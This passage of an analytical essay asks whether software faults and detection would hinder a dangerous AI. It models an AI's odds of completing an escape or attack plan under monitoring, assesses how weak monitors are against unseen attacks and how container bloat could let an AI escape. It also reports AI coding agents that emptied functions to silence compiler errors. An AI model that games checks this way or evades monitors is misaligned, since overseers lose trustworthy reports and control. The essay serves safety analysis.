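The AI is equally unreliable in every row of the middle column, so detection alone lowers its chance of success from 89 per cent to 4 per cent. Extra tries help little once someone is watching. If *p* is the chance that a single try succeeds and *d* is the chance that a failed try ends the attempt, the AI's chance of ever succeeding is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*), even with unlimited tries. With no detection, *d* is zero and that chance is 100 per cent for any *p* above zero.

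Unreliability by itself therefore only delays an AI's success. An AI that managed each step 80 per cent of the time would succeed about once in 800 tries. If its failures went unnoticed, it would have an even chance of succeeding within about 560 tries, which might not take long for a program running in many copies. If each failure carried a 10 per cent risk of discovery, its chance of success would be about 1 per cent, however many times it was prepared to try. The right-hand column shows that reliability still matters a good deal when some failures are detected, but developers are working hard to make their systems more reliable, so it seems unwise to count on their failing.

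Bugs can help engineers detect an attack. In the earlier example of the customer's name, an attacker who gets the length slightly wrong crashes the program instead of taking it over, and a crash is relatively easy to notice. Faulty software may protect people better by exposing a clumsy AI than by stopping it.

All of these figures depend on how the tries are related. If the obstacle that stops the first try would also stop the rest, such as a password the AI cannot get, the chance of success stays at 4 per cent even with fifty tries. If the AI learns from its failures, later tries are more likely to succeed. The calculation also assumes that the AI must return to the first step after every failure, which favours the defenders. An AI that could repeat only the failed step, with the same 10 per cent risk of discovery each time, would complete the plan about 72 per cent of the time.

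Layered defences add steps to the AI's plan and give defenders more places to notice a failure. They also make retries riskier, since an alarm at one layer can prompt people to close the others. But software does most of the detecting, so the argument about faulty safeguards applies here too. If there is a one-in-five chance that a fault makes the monitor miss everything, the AI's chance of success over fifty full tries rises from 31 to about 42 per cent. Detection can also be slow in practice. When two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI failed to detect the activity for days, according to a news report copied into the forum thread *Agentic-AI/LLM 'misbehavior' or 'going rogue'*.

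The calculation also assumes that whoever notices a failed try can stop the AI from trying again. Joy was troubled by a passage in a book by Kurzweil about people who depend so heavily on their machines that "turning them off would amount to suicide". Its author turned out to be Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, but Joy saw some merit in the reasoning. For people that dependent, even a perfect monitor would make little difference, because the AI would still get its fifty tries.

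## The case that faults reflect cost and can be removed

Both earlier positions take bad software for granted, but *Why software has bugs*, an undated blog post, argues that programmers could write software without bugs. They seldom do, it says, because for the vast majority of applications the result would not be worth the extra time and money. The post holds that people will get correct software once they depend on it heavily enough to pay for correctness. Its writer has worked in AI, leaving DeepMind to join the UK's AI Security Institute, according to *Reflections on AISI* on the same blog. If the post is right, the faults that Lanier was counting on will last only as long as removing them costs more than tolerating them.

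### Who pays for correctness

Sellers often have good reason to release software before it works properly. *Why most software is buggy* explains that developers who release early start earning and hear about bugs from their users, while competitors who wait for a bug-free product get neither revenue nor bug reports. Hypothesis' *The Economics of Software Correctness* contrasts this with NASA, where a single bug can waste billions of dollars and years of work and kill many people. Most customers tolerate more bugs. Ball, in *How many bugs are you willing to tolerate in your codebase?*, says nobody abandons a banking app over five bugs as long as the money is where it should be.

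Some people expect AI to be buggy because commercial software is. A defender of the cost view compares them to someone who concludes that no railway could bear the weight of a train because a childhood toy broke. The comparison assumes that AI developers can build the way railway engineers do, and that they usually do so.

*Why software has bugs* gives computer processors and car software as examples of correctness that people paid for. Processors are a fairly good example, although chipmakers publish lists of known errors in them. Cars are a worse example. The computer scientist Regehr observes that cars and televisions have become far more prone to software malfunctions as they have come to contain more software.

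OpenSSL, with its one or two maintainers, is also hard for the theory to explain. Its users together had a lot to lose from a flaw like Heartbleed, but no single user had much reason to pay to prevent one. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) argue that major software failures cost enough to justify far more research into verification, and wider use of it. So the number of faults in a program probably depends on how much the people who can fix them stand to lose, which may be much less than everyone else does. An AI developer loses money whenever its own servers crash, but a fault in a safeguard might mainly hurt outsiders.

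Wolfram's *Towards a Theory of Bugs* offers a rival explanation, closer to Lanier's suspicion that the difficulty is intrinsic to software. It attributes bugs to computational irreducibility, the idea that for many programs there is no quicker way to learn what they will do than to run them. But like Turing's theorem, this doesn't prevent engineers from writing programs that are easier to predict. A few teams have tried to do that, or at least to make their software correct almost regardless of cost.

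### Software built to be correct

The Space Shuttle's main onboard program was the Primary Avionics Software System. Its managers believed that engineers had to build quality in from the start, and they collected data throughout to check whether this was happening, according to the National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). NASA's *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy* describes how, when a serious fault slipped through, the team tried to find every other fault that the same flawed procedure had produced, and then to improve the procedure.

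According to SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross*, a change to the software typically went through about nine months of testing in simulators and another six in a special NASA laboratory. The article reports that only three software errors had appeared in flight over the previous 12 years, and that none had endangered a crew or a mission's success. The software was not perfect, though legend sometimes says it was. Orr (2015) describes how the team tracked faults that could have killed a crew, recording when each one entered the software and when someone found it.

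Few companies could wait 15 months to release a change. The Shuttle team also had to prepare for an unusually narrow range of uses, since its software controlled one kind of vehicle, flown by a trained crew who weren't trying to break the software.

The team behind seL4 went further and used formal verification. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating system core that controls which programs may use which parts of the machine. Klein (2009) presented what he and his colleagues believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel always follows its specification. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, a language close to raw machine instructions. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and left out the assembly and the code that starts the system. It ran to 200,000 lines, about 27 for every line verified. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that gives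 these figures, estimates that the whole effort took about 25 person-years.

That works out at about 300 verified lines per person per year. TensorFlow was growing by about half a million lines a year when Zhang and colleagues studied it, so verifying the new code alone would take nearly 1,700 people at that rate. This crude estimate may be too high, because the 25 years included new research and tools that later projects could reuse, or too low, because proofs about a sprawling framework might be much harder than proofs about a kernel designed to be verified.

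The best evidence that such proofs work in practice comes from CompCert, a compiler for C with a proof that the compiled program does what its source code says. Researchers tested it and other compilers with Csmith, a generator of random programs, to look for *wrong-code errors*, in which the compiler produces a program that gives wrong results, without any warning. After about six years of processor time on CompCert, the version then under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find such an error, according to the passage that the seL4 project quotes from their paper. Every other compiler had bugs in its middle end, the stage that mostly optimises the code, and CompCert had none there. The proof therefore seems to have removed the kind of fault that users are least likely to notice.

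### What a proof establishes

Leroy's *Milner award lecture* quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. For example, the hypothetical program from earlier reserves 64 characters for a customer's name. No tester could try every 64-letter name, because there are 26⁶⁴ of them, a number with 91 digits.

To prove the program safe, an engineer needs a specification, such as "whatever the input, the program never writes outside the reserved space", and an exact mathematical description of what each instruction does to the computer's memory. The proof then divides all possible inputs into two cases. If a name has *n* characters and *n* is at most 64, the program copies them into positions 1 to *n*, which all lie inside the reserved space. If *n* is more than 64, the program rejects the name and copies nothing. The program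 is therefore safe for every possible name, including those that nobody has ever typed.

Finally, a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before it. If the programmer forgot the length check, the engineer cannot prove the second case, because the program would copy the long name anyway and the claim would be false. The engineer can then use the failed proof to find the fault.

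This example proves only one safety property. The seL4 proof establishes *functional correctness*, meaning that the code follows a full description of how the kernel should behave in every situation. The kernel therefore never crashes, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. One early assumption was that the compiler translated the C code correctly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the machine code in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, and proved that the kernel enforces its rules about which program may access what.

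Someone still has to trust the proof checker. Helwer (2018), in *Formal Verification, Casually Explained*, points out that a proof only has to give better guarantees than code review, testing and experience in use, which he considers a low bar. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, builds on the idea of "possibly perfect" software, for which engineers can estimate the probability of imperfection. If they estimate it at one in a thousand, the chance of a failure on any given occasion is at most one in a thousand, because perfect software never fails.

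### What a proof leaves out

A proof cannot make up for a bad specification. If the specification requires the name program to reject anything over 64 characters, the program may satisfy it and still turn away a customer with a very long name. Regehr points out that most real systems have no formal specification.

Many faults also arise where one component meets another, or where software meets the world. Programmers often don't specify what a component needs from the others, such as a working network or enough free memory. In the CrowdStrike failure, two parts of the sensor were mismatched. If the engineers had written 21 values into one part's specification and 20 into the other's, separate proofs about each part could have succeeded. A proof that the whole sensor never reads outside its memory would have exposed the mismatch, but proofs about whole systems cost more. Proofs also rely on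 a description of the hardware, which no longer holds when a memory chip fails.

The weights of an AI model are a harder problem. An engineer could prove that the serving code does the arithmetic exactly as the model's design requires. But the proof would not show that the model's answers are true or harmless, because nobody knows how to write "gives good advice" as a mathematical specification. Money alone would not solve this, so the cost view applies much better to the rest of the AI stack than to the model.

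Even in the stack, AI developers have built on ordinary software, including the large general-purpose frameworks that Zhang and colleagues described, rather than working as railway engineers do. That is consistent with the cost view, since a developer can restart a crashed server at little expense. Programmers in general have made the same choice. Regehr notes in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* that correctness proofs never became a mainstream way to improve software because they remained "almost unbelievably difficult" to produce for real systems, while lighter tools that automatically catch shallow errors spread widely.

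### Whether AI makes correctness cheaper

People wrote the seL4 proof by hand and a machine checked it. Language models might take over the writing even if they are unreliable, because the checker rejects any step that does not follow and failed attempts waste only computing time. Mathematicians already use language models to write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, though they have also found bugs in the results. The checker can confirm that a proof establishes its stated theorem, but not that the theorem is the one people needed. If one AI wrote the program, the specification and the proof, someone would still have to read the specification carefully, especially if they doubted the AI's aims.

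A less ambitious approach is to rewrite software in a programming language that rules out certain faults. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the language Zig to Rust. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and Bun had leaked memory and crashed when it used memory it had already released. Rust's compiler rejects most code that uses memory after releasing it, except in blocks the programmer marks "unsafe". In effect, the compiler automatically proves one narrow property of every program it accepts.

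Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it into Rust by hand, with no time for other improvements. He says his team would never have done it. Instead, he used about 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another corrected it. At one point the copies silenced compiler errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty ones, so Sumner changed their instructions. After 11 days, the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

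Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in a good result. He reports that the new version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known regressions (new faults in things that used to work), all since repaired. Prisma, an outside company that runs Bun on its servers, repeated a test in which the old version had leaked memory until the system killed it. The new version's memory use stayed flat. Bun (2026) released the Rust version on 20 August, and an update two weeks later fixed another 202 issues, though not all of them necessarily came from the translation.

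One of the regressions again involved a bounds check. The translation left too little room for a list of long file names, and large projects filled it. This exposed an old counting mistake that the AI had copied from the Zig code. On Mac and Linux, the Zig version had no bounds checks and would have written past the end of the list, but the Rust version crashed. The translation made Bun more fragile at that spot because the mistake was easier to trigger, but less dangerous because it was much harder to exploit.

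Kelley (2026), who leads the Zig project, criticizes the port in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* but shares the view that faults reflect cost. He thinks that the main way to eliminate bugs, in any language, is to spend engineering time on them, and that Bun's developers had not done so. He also asks how tests that missed so many bugs in the old code could be good enough for a million lines of new code. The tests could not catch everything, as the 19 regressions show, but they were mainly meant to detect differences between the two versions, which is easier than detecting every fault. The Rust compiler also caught some mistakes that the tests had missed.

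The result may be hard to repeat on other projects. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists what a team would need, including a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests. In a translation, the old program also serves as a kind of specification, because the new one should do the same things, while most new software has nothing like that to work from.

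### Cheap to find, less cheap to fix

Lawson (2026), in *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*, writes that a programmer using AI to review ordinary code can find about as many bugs in a complex system as they ask it to look for, so they must decide when to stop. Finding bugs has become nearly free, he writes, but each fix takes thought, may introduce another bug and often makes the code harder to understand. In his experience, AI agents are bad at seeing that a simpler design would remove a whole group of bugs, so they patch each one separately.

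The people who judge the reports also get tired. Lawson admits that the reports exhaust him, and suspects that many of his peers have stopped paying attention to them. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database program that Bun includes, accept AI bug reports that come with a reproducible test but refuse code written by AI agents. Willison (2026) reports that the project received so many AI-generated reports of varying quality that it gave them a separate forum.

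Lawson sees no sign that software has become more polished since AI coding began. He concludes that people's tolerance for bugs has not changed, and that cheap AI labour may produce more apps with more features and about as many bugs as before. Kurzweil made a similar point about faster chips, which people used to run new functions. But a team that cares more about quality can use the same tools to write better code, as Lawson recommends in an earlier post, *Using AI to write better code more slowly*. That choice matters more than the average quality of software, because the people who run an AI decide how much to improve its stack, whatever others do with other software.

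### Whose software gets cleaned first

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on Bun and switched to the Rust version in June. So an AI has already rewritten part of the software that an AI agent depends on, and Sumner reports that, apart from a slightly faster start on Linux, "barely anyone noticed". This weakens Lanier's argument, which assumes that such software will stay brittle and need constant human maintenance. The argument still has some support, since Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching over the process, and the machine that ran it ran out of disk space and crashed several times. But one person supervising a rewrite is far less human labor than the planet of helpdesks Lanier described.

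If fixing bugs became cheaper, the opposing argument would also weaken. An AI trying to break into a bank or a factory would find fewer openings if the owners had repaired their software. But there are millions of such owners, each with its own budget and tolerance for bugs. AI developers have more money and skill, and every crash of their own systems costs them money. If faults reflect cost, these developers will probably fix their software long before a small hospital replaces its appointment system. In the meantime, a dangerous AI could be running on reliable software while most of its targets still had many vulnerabilities.

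Developers could instead put some of that effort into safeguards. Parts of a sandbox are well suited to proof, because a sandbox can be small and a rule such as "no program in here may write to memory out there" is precise enough to verify. The seL4 team proved something similar about access control, and 25 person-years is not much for a company that spends billions on computers. A monitor that has to recognise harmful plans in an AI's output would be harder to verify, because its makers would first have to specify what a harmful plan looks like.

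## What fault counts say about how often software fails

Few programs will ever have a proof like seL4's, so most software, including most of what surrounds an AI, will keep some of its faults. Those faults can hold an AI back only if they cause failures. Multiplying a program's size by its defect density gives a rough count of its faults, but that count is a poor guide to how often the program will fail, because some faults cause trouble every day and others probably never will.

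### Counting faults

Nobody knows how many faults a large program has. A published fault density includes only the faults people found, so it depends on when and how hard they looked.

Some carefully documented figures come from telecommunications. Fenton and Ohlsson (2000) counted the faults in two releases of a telephone switching system. Andersson and Runeson (2007) repeated the analysis on three projects for consumer products. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) repeated it on five releases of Ericsson's software for mobile phone exchanges.

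| Study | Faults per 1,000 lines found before release | Faults per 1,000 lines found after release | What "after release" covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and Ohlsson | 6.0 to 6.1 | 0.27 to 0.63 | Site tests and the first year of use |
| Andersson and Runeson | 0.6 to 1.7 | 0.03 to 0.07 | Site tests and the first months of use |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues | 1.1 to 3.5 | 0.20 to 0.83 | Site tests only |

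The same program can have very different fault densities depending on the stage at which people count the faults. In one release that Fenton and Ohlsson studied, the density before release was more than twenty times the density after it. Galinac Grbac and colleagues conclude that densities are of the same order of magnitude across releases and settings. This is reasonable for successive releases of one product, but it overstates the similarity across the three studies, where densities before release differ by a factor of ten.

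The label "after release" can also mislead. The 2013 study's "post-release" faults all come from site tests, which take place after engineers connect the product to a network but before it goes into operation. Testers found these faults, and customers may never have encountered any of them. Other things being equal, a count that includes a year of real use should be higher, but the narrowest definition in the table goes with the highest figure. The studies must also differ in some other way, such as the software or the effort that went into testing it.

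Even a count of faults found in real use can stop too early. A consultant writing on DevelopSense, a site about software testing, recalls a client whose managers tracked the faults customers reported in the first six months after a release. The customers were large, cautious companies that typically took eighteen months to two years to install an update everywhere, and the bug reports started "falling like rain" only after that.

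People also disagree about what to count. The 2013 study counted one fault for each place in the source code that needed correcting, and left out duplicate reports and reports that needed no change to the code. A team that counted every complaint would get a higher fault density from the same program. Lines of code are also an inconsistent unit. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, point out that a line of assembly language is not comparable to a line in a higher-level language, which can do much more. Rewriting a program in half as many lines while keeping all its faults would double its fault density.

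Bloat can even make a program's fault density look better. Suppose a program of a million lines has 1,000 faults, and its makers add half a million unneeded but carefully written lines with only 250 faults. The density falls from 1 fault per thousand lines to about 0.83, although the program now has a quarter more faults.

### Why a high count can be good news

A high density of faults found before release might mean that the programmers were careless or the testers were thorough. Fenton and Ohlsson found evidence for the second explanation. In their two releases, 93 and 77 per cent of the faults found before release were in modules (separate parts of the program) where nobody found any faults afterwards. Fenton and Neil concluded that a module's fault density before release is "worse than nothing" as a guide to its quality, because a high density more likely reflects extensive testing. They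 lacked data on testing effort, so they could not check this directly, and they did not claim that the result would hold for other systems.

The original result mostly did not hold in the later studies, where the corresponding share was between 13 and 36 per cent (2007) and between 2 and 26 per cent (2013). In those systems, modules with many faults before release tended to have many afterwards. A manager who relied on either result would have been wrong about the other company's product, or even about another product from the same company, since the original and 2013 studies were both done at Ericsson.

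Faults clustered in all three studies. In the 2013 study, the fifth of modules with the most faults contained 63 to 80 per cent of the faults found before release. Those modules made up only 23 to 32 per cent of the code, and the correlation between a module's size and its number of faults was weak. More code brings more faults on average, but a large module does not necessarily have many, so cutting a program's size by a third might remove far more or far less than a third of its faults.

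### Faults that almost never cause a failure

When a software company fixes a fault that one customer has reported, its other customers have to decide whether to install the fix before the fault affects them. Installing it takes work, and the fix may contain a new fault. To inform that decision, Edward Adams modelled failures as random events and estimated how often each fault would cause one, in a 1984 paper in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*.

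He studied eight large systems and found that only about 2 per cent of the faults had a mean time to failure of less than 50 years. A customer would have to run the program for at least 50 years, on average, to encounter any particular one of the others. Such faults are still found because many customers run the same program. A fault that appears once in 50 years on one machine will cause about 20 failures a year across 1,000 machines.

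Most of the benefit of installing fixes early therefore came from a few faults that often caused trouble, and these were usually found early in the software's life. Adams thought that once a program had been in use for hundreds of months, a typical customer would do better to ignore most new fixes until a problem appeared.

Because faults differ this much in how often they cause failures, fault density is nearly useless for comparing the reliability of two programs. Suppose one program has 1,000 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, and another of the same size has ten faults that each cause a failure once a month. The first program fails about once in five years and the second about every three days, although its fault density is a hundredth of the first's. In *A Critique of Software Defect Prediction Models*, Fenton and Neil describe the relationship between defects and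 failures as "as yet, unknown", and they consider existing prediction methods weak because they cannot handle it.

### A limit that depends on hours of use

The number of faults a program started with and how long people have used it together set an upper limit on how often it should fail. Bishop and Bloomfield worked out this limit for Britain's nuclear industry in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996). They reasoned that somebody will probably have already found and fixed any fault that often causes failures, so each remaining fault should add little to the failure rate.

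Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate of *r* per hour of use, and the program's makers fix it after the first failure. The chance that the fault is still there after *T* hours is e⁻ʳᵀ. If it is, it adds *r* to the program's failure rate, so its expected contribution is *r*e⁻ʳᵀ.

The derivative of this expression with respect to *r* is (1 − *rT*)e⁻ʳᵀ, which is zero when *r* equals 1/*T*. The fault with the largest expected contribution is therefore one that causes a failure on average once in the time that the program has been in use, and its expected contribution is 1/(e*T*). The table shows this for a program with a million hours of use.

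| How often the fault causes a failure | Chance that it is still there | Expected failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.0005 |
| Once in 200,000 hours | 0.7% | 0.03 |
| Once in 1 million hours | 37% | 0.37 |
| Once in 10 million hours | 90% | 0.09 |
| Once in 100 million hours | 99% | 0.01 |

If the program started with *N* faults, its expected failure rate is at most *N* times the worst single contribution of 1/(e*T*), or *N*/(e*T*). The average time between failures is then at least e*T*/*N*. Bishop and Bloomfield call this result surprising because anyone who can estimate *N* at release can use it to make a long-term prediction without having seen the program fail.

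A program of a million lines with one fault per thousand lines has 1,000 faults at release. That fault rate is slightly above the highest figure after release in the telecommunications studies. After a million hours of combined use, which 114 machines running continuously would complete in a year, the average time between failures on any one machine is at least 2.718 × 1,000,000 / 1,000, or about 2,700 hours. That is nearly four months of continuous running.

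Halving the number of faults improves this limit as much as doubling the hours of use. A popular program can therefore become fairly reliable even if its makers were careless, as long as they fix the faults that users report. Raymond blamed Lanier's complaints on one company's bad engineering, but a well-made program with few users may fail more often than a badly made one with many.

### How bloat changes the limit

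Bloat affects the limit through *N*, the fault density multiplied by the program's size. If the program doubles in size at the same fault density, it has 2,000 faults, and the guaranteed time between failures falls to about 1,360 hours. Its users would have to run it for another million hours to restore the earlier guarantee. This agrees with Hubert's view that the amount of code matters as much as its quality.

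New code reduces reliability more than this suggests, because it starts with no hours of use. At one fault per thousand lines, the half a million lines that TensorFlow was gaining each year would add 500 faults. If they all arrived in a single update, they could still cause a failure as often as every 54 hours after the first 10,000 hours of use, even if the older code had become very reliable. If developers keep adding features, a program may never get enough hours of use to become reliable.

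However, the formula counts every fault, including those in features that nobody opens. Such a fault has a failure rate of zero under normal use, so it doesn't make the program less reliable. Bloat therefore always weakens the guarantee, but it makes the program less reliable only if the unneeded code runs. For reliability, Wirth's complaint about features that every customer has to take is more serious than a complaint about features that are installed but never run.

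### How far the limit is from real programs

A program reaches the limit only if all its faults cause failures equally often, and then only at one moment in its life. Adams found that real faults vary enormously in how often they cause failures, so real programs should fail less often than the limit allows. Suppose the thousand faults are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from those that cause a failure once in 1,000 hours to those that cause one once in 100 million hours. After a million hours of use, the program would fail about once in 11,600 hours, roughly a quarter as often as the limit allows. Bishop and Bloomfield estimate that the limit will be too pessimistic by less than a factor of ten for most realistic systems. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, uses a more realistic spread of faults to obtain a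 less pessimistic limit.

The same imaginary program also shows that the number of faults is only loosely related to how often software fails. At its release it fails about once every 11.5 hours. A million hours later, after its makers have removed many of the faults, it fails a thousand times less often, even though about 350 of the original 1,000 remain.

Bishop and Bloomfield compared their formula with records from several real programs. In one experiment, researchers ran three versions of a program side by side and found 31 faults. Most of the times between failures were longer than the formula's minimum, and the one that fell far short came from a faulty repair. In a telephone exchange system, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum, but it dropped when engineers installed the system at new sites, where people probably used it differently. These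 comparisons support the theory, but they were not quite predictions. In the experiment, *N* was the number of faults eventually found, and for the telephone exchanges it was one and a half times the number already known. Someone making a real prediction at release would have to rely on a published density, with the problems described above.

### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that removing one fault does not change how often the others cause failures, that programmers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that the operational profile (the mix of inputs and conditions) stays the same.

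Programmers often need several reports before they can find a fault. If they need ten failures instead of one, the limit becomes ten times worse, and the guarantee in the example falls from about 2,700 hours to about 270. Silent faults are worse, because nobody repairs a fault whose failures go unnoticed, however long the program has been in use. Customers who don't install the fixes also don't benefit from them.

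Faulty repairs matter less in this theory than in models that forecast by extending a trend, because the theory's argument applies to a new fault as soon as a repair introduces it. In discussing how the American military buys software, the National Academies give faulty repairs as the most important reason these models are of limited use for predicting the reliability of a system still in development.

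The operational profile can change without anybody intending it. Chillarege and Bassin (1995) studied a large IBM operating system for two years after its release and found that the conditions that turned its faults into failures changed over time. Bishop and Bloomfield show that such changes do little harm in the long run if a program alternates between several kinds of use, since it eventually runs for enough hours in each. But when a program enters a new kind of use, it has no hours there, so *T* is zero and the formula sets no limit on the failure rate.

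The machines that crashed in the CrowdStrike failure, for example, had probably run the sensor for billions of hours in total between February and July 2024. By the formula, any single fault that survived so much use should cause failures extremely rarely. But in all that time the sensor had never been tested with a real criterion in the 21st field, so that use was no evidence that the July update was safe.

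### Reliable for its users and open to attackers

The formula applies to chance failures (Schneier's "Murphy's computer") but not to attacks ("Satan's computer"), because an attacker deliberately changes the operational profile. A fault that causes a failure once in 10 million hours of ordinary use has a 90 per cent chance of causing none in the first million. Those failure-free hours don't protect against someone who knows which input triggers the fault, because they only show that ordinary users rarely send that input.

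The imaginary program with 350 remaining faults would run for about 16 months between failures, which most people would call reliable. If 1 per cent of those faults were vulnerabilities, as in Anderson's example, the program would have three or four, and an attacker might need only one. So a program can be reliable enough for people's work and still be unsafe to connect to the internet.

Faults get fixed when users run into them, so the ones that ordinary use doesn't trigger remain. Adams's advice to wait for a problem before installing most fixes was sensible for a customer in 1984 who worried about accidents, but it would be dangerous for one who worried about attackers, because the first sign of a problem might be a successful attack. Bloat also matters more when there are attackers, because a fault in a feature that no legitimate user opens never causes a failure and so never gets fixed.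 It may still be there years later when an attacker opens that feature.

Testers can sometimes adjust for a difference between the mix of inputs they tested and the mix in actual use. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo give a way to estimate how confident testers can be in a system when the two differ. But adjusting for an attacker would be hard, because nobody knows in advance what an attacker will send, and a clever one will choose inputs the testers left out.

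Lanier's side could answer that an AI attempting something unprecedented would also leave the familiar profile, using other people's programs in ways their makers had never tried and perhaps setting off failures that ordinary users never see. This is a reasonable point about the software the AI acts on, though some of those failures would be weaknesses it was looking to exploit. The point is weaker for the AI's own stack. The code that serves a model does much the same arithmetic whether the model is writing a poem or planning a crime, so the plan would run mostly on code that millions of harmless requests had already exercised.

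### What testing cannot show

Engineers who design aircraft controls whose failure would be catastrophic often aim for no more than one failure per billion hours. If a program has exactly that rate, its chance of running for *T* hours without failing is e raised to the power −*T*/1,000,000,000. Testers who want any worse program to have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing need about 3 billion hours without a failure. One machine would take about 340,000 years to run that long. A thousand machines would take about 340 years, or longer if one of them failed.

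Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), concluded that statistical methods cannot establish that software fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. Models of how reliability grows as programmers remove faults do not avoid the problem. Under Bishop and Bloomfield's formula, a program that started with 1,000 faults would need about 370 billion hours of use, or 42 million years on one machine, before that failure rate could be guaranteed. Even a program that started with a single fault would need 42,000 years.

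Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and run them together. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But two teams may well find the same part of a problem difficult and make mistakes there, in which case their failures might not be independent. To confirm independence by testing, engineers would have to wait for failures about as rare as the ones they were trying to rule out. Butler and Finelli extend their conclusion to this kind of software.

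Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered combining several kinds of evidence, such as test results, the system's structure and the quality of the engineering. They thought this would let engineers justify a higher level of reliability, but not a high enough one, and that no solution existed at the time for systems that rely on complex software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category, while another part of the standard recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

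These results show that people can know only so much about a program's reliability before they use it, but they don't show that the program will fail. The automated landing software that Kurzweil praised may be as good as he believed, even though no practical test could have shown it in advance. A NASA page argues that, since nobody can measure reliability at this level, developers of life-critical systems must use formal methods, such as the proofs behind seL4. Those proofs have gaps, but they don't require 340,000 years of testing.

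Widely used software can accumulate more operating hours than a laboratory can. The 8.5 million machines in the CrowdStrike failure were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, so if all the others were running, together they would complete a billion hours in little more than an hour. Finding faults through use works well for a text editor, because users lose little when they encounter one, but it is a bad method for a system whose first failure could be a disaster.

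A good operating record is also very little help in judging a safeguard against a dangerous AI. A monitor might read millions of harmless outputs every day and build up an excellent record, but it would have almost no record on the outputs it is meant to catch. Its developers can find some faults by testing it on imitation attacks, but those attacks will be based on their own idea of what an attack looks like.

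## Whether faults in an AI's own software stop it or misdirect it

Several groups of researchers have sorted through the public bug reports for the main programs used to train and run AI models. Others have measured how much of this software an AI system needs. These studies give some idea of how often a fault stops an AI altogether and how often it leaves the AI running but changes what it does.

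### Code that an AI never uses

Zhang and colleagues, who tracked the growth of TensorFlow and PyTorch, also measured the bloat in 15 machine learning containers. They ran each container on a typical job, recorded which files the job opened, and removed the rest. In 13 of the 15, the removed files made up more than half of the container's size, and in the worst case 80 per cent. The containers they tested afterwards worked just as well. One took 13 days to train an image classifier both before and after the removal, and the classifier was 66 per cent accurate each time.

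The effect on security was much larger, because the unused files held between 66 and 99 per cent of the containers' known vulnerabilities. The phrase used for this in the study's abstract, bloat "exacerbating vulnerabilities by up to 99%", understates the worst case. If 99 of a container's 100 vulnerabilities are in files it does not need, bloat has multiplied the number by a hundred. Most of the vulnerabilities were in general-purpose packages, not machine learning ones. This doesn't show that machine learning code is safer, since the scanners could find only vulnerabilities already reported, and people may have searched the general-purpose packages harder.

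Removing whole files leaves the bloat inside the files that remain. In *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025) therefore looked inside the shared libraries, the large files of machine code that make up most of a framework. They tested four frameworks on ten jobs. Up to 72 per cent of the code for the computer's main processor was unnecessary, as was up to 75 per cent of the code for its GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI). One reason is that a library carries GPU code for several generations of chip, but a machine can load only the code that matches its own. Removing the unnecessary code cut running time by up to 45 per cent and peak memory use by up to 75 per cent.

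These results match what Wirth described, but they only weakly support Lanier's hope. Code that never runs cannot cause a failure, so this bloat makes an AI slower and more expensive without making it crash. It does leave security holes that an intruder could use to steal the weights, or that the AI itself could use to escape if its developers rely on the container to confine it.

### What the reported bugs do

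Inference engines are ready-made programs for serving models. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 929 bugs in five popular engines. Crashes accounted for 65 per cent of the symptoms, unexpected output for 13 per cent, features that did not work for 11 per cent, speed or memory problems for 6 per cent, and hangs for 4 per cent. The study classifies only 1 per cent as "silent errors", but its definition is narrow. An engine that prints garbled characters or repeats the letter "e" without warning counts as unexpected output. Counting such cases as silent, as the usual definition does, brings the silent share closer to one in seven.

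Many of the crashes happened before the model did any work. Of the bugs that appeared while people were installing an engine, 99 per cent made it crash or hang. The share was 83 per cent when they were converting a model to the engine's format, and 59 per cent once the engine was loading models and answering requests. The faults most likely to stop an AI are therefore the ones its developers are most likely to find before it starts running.

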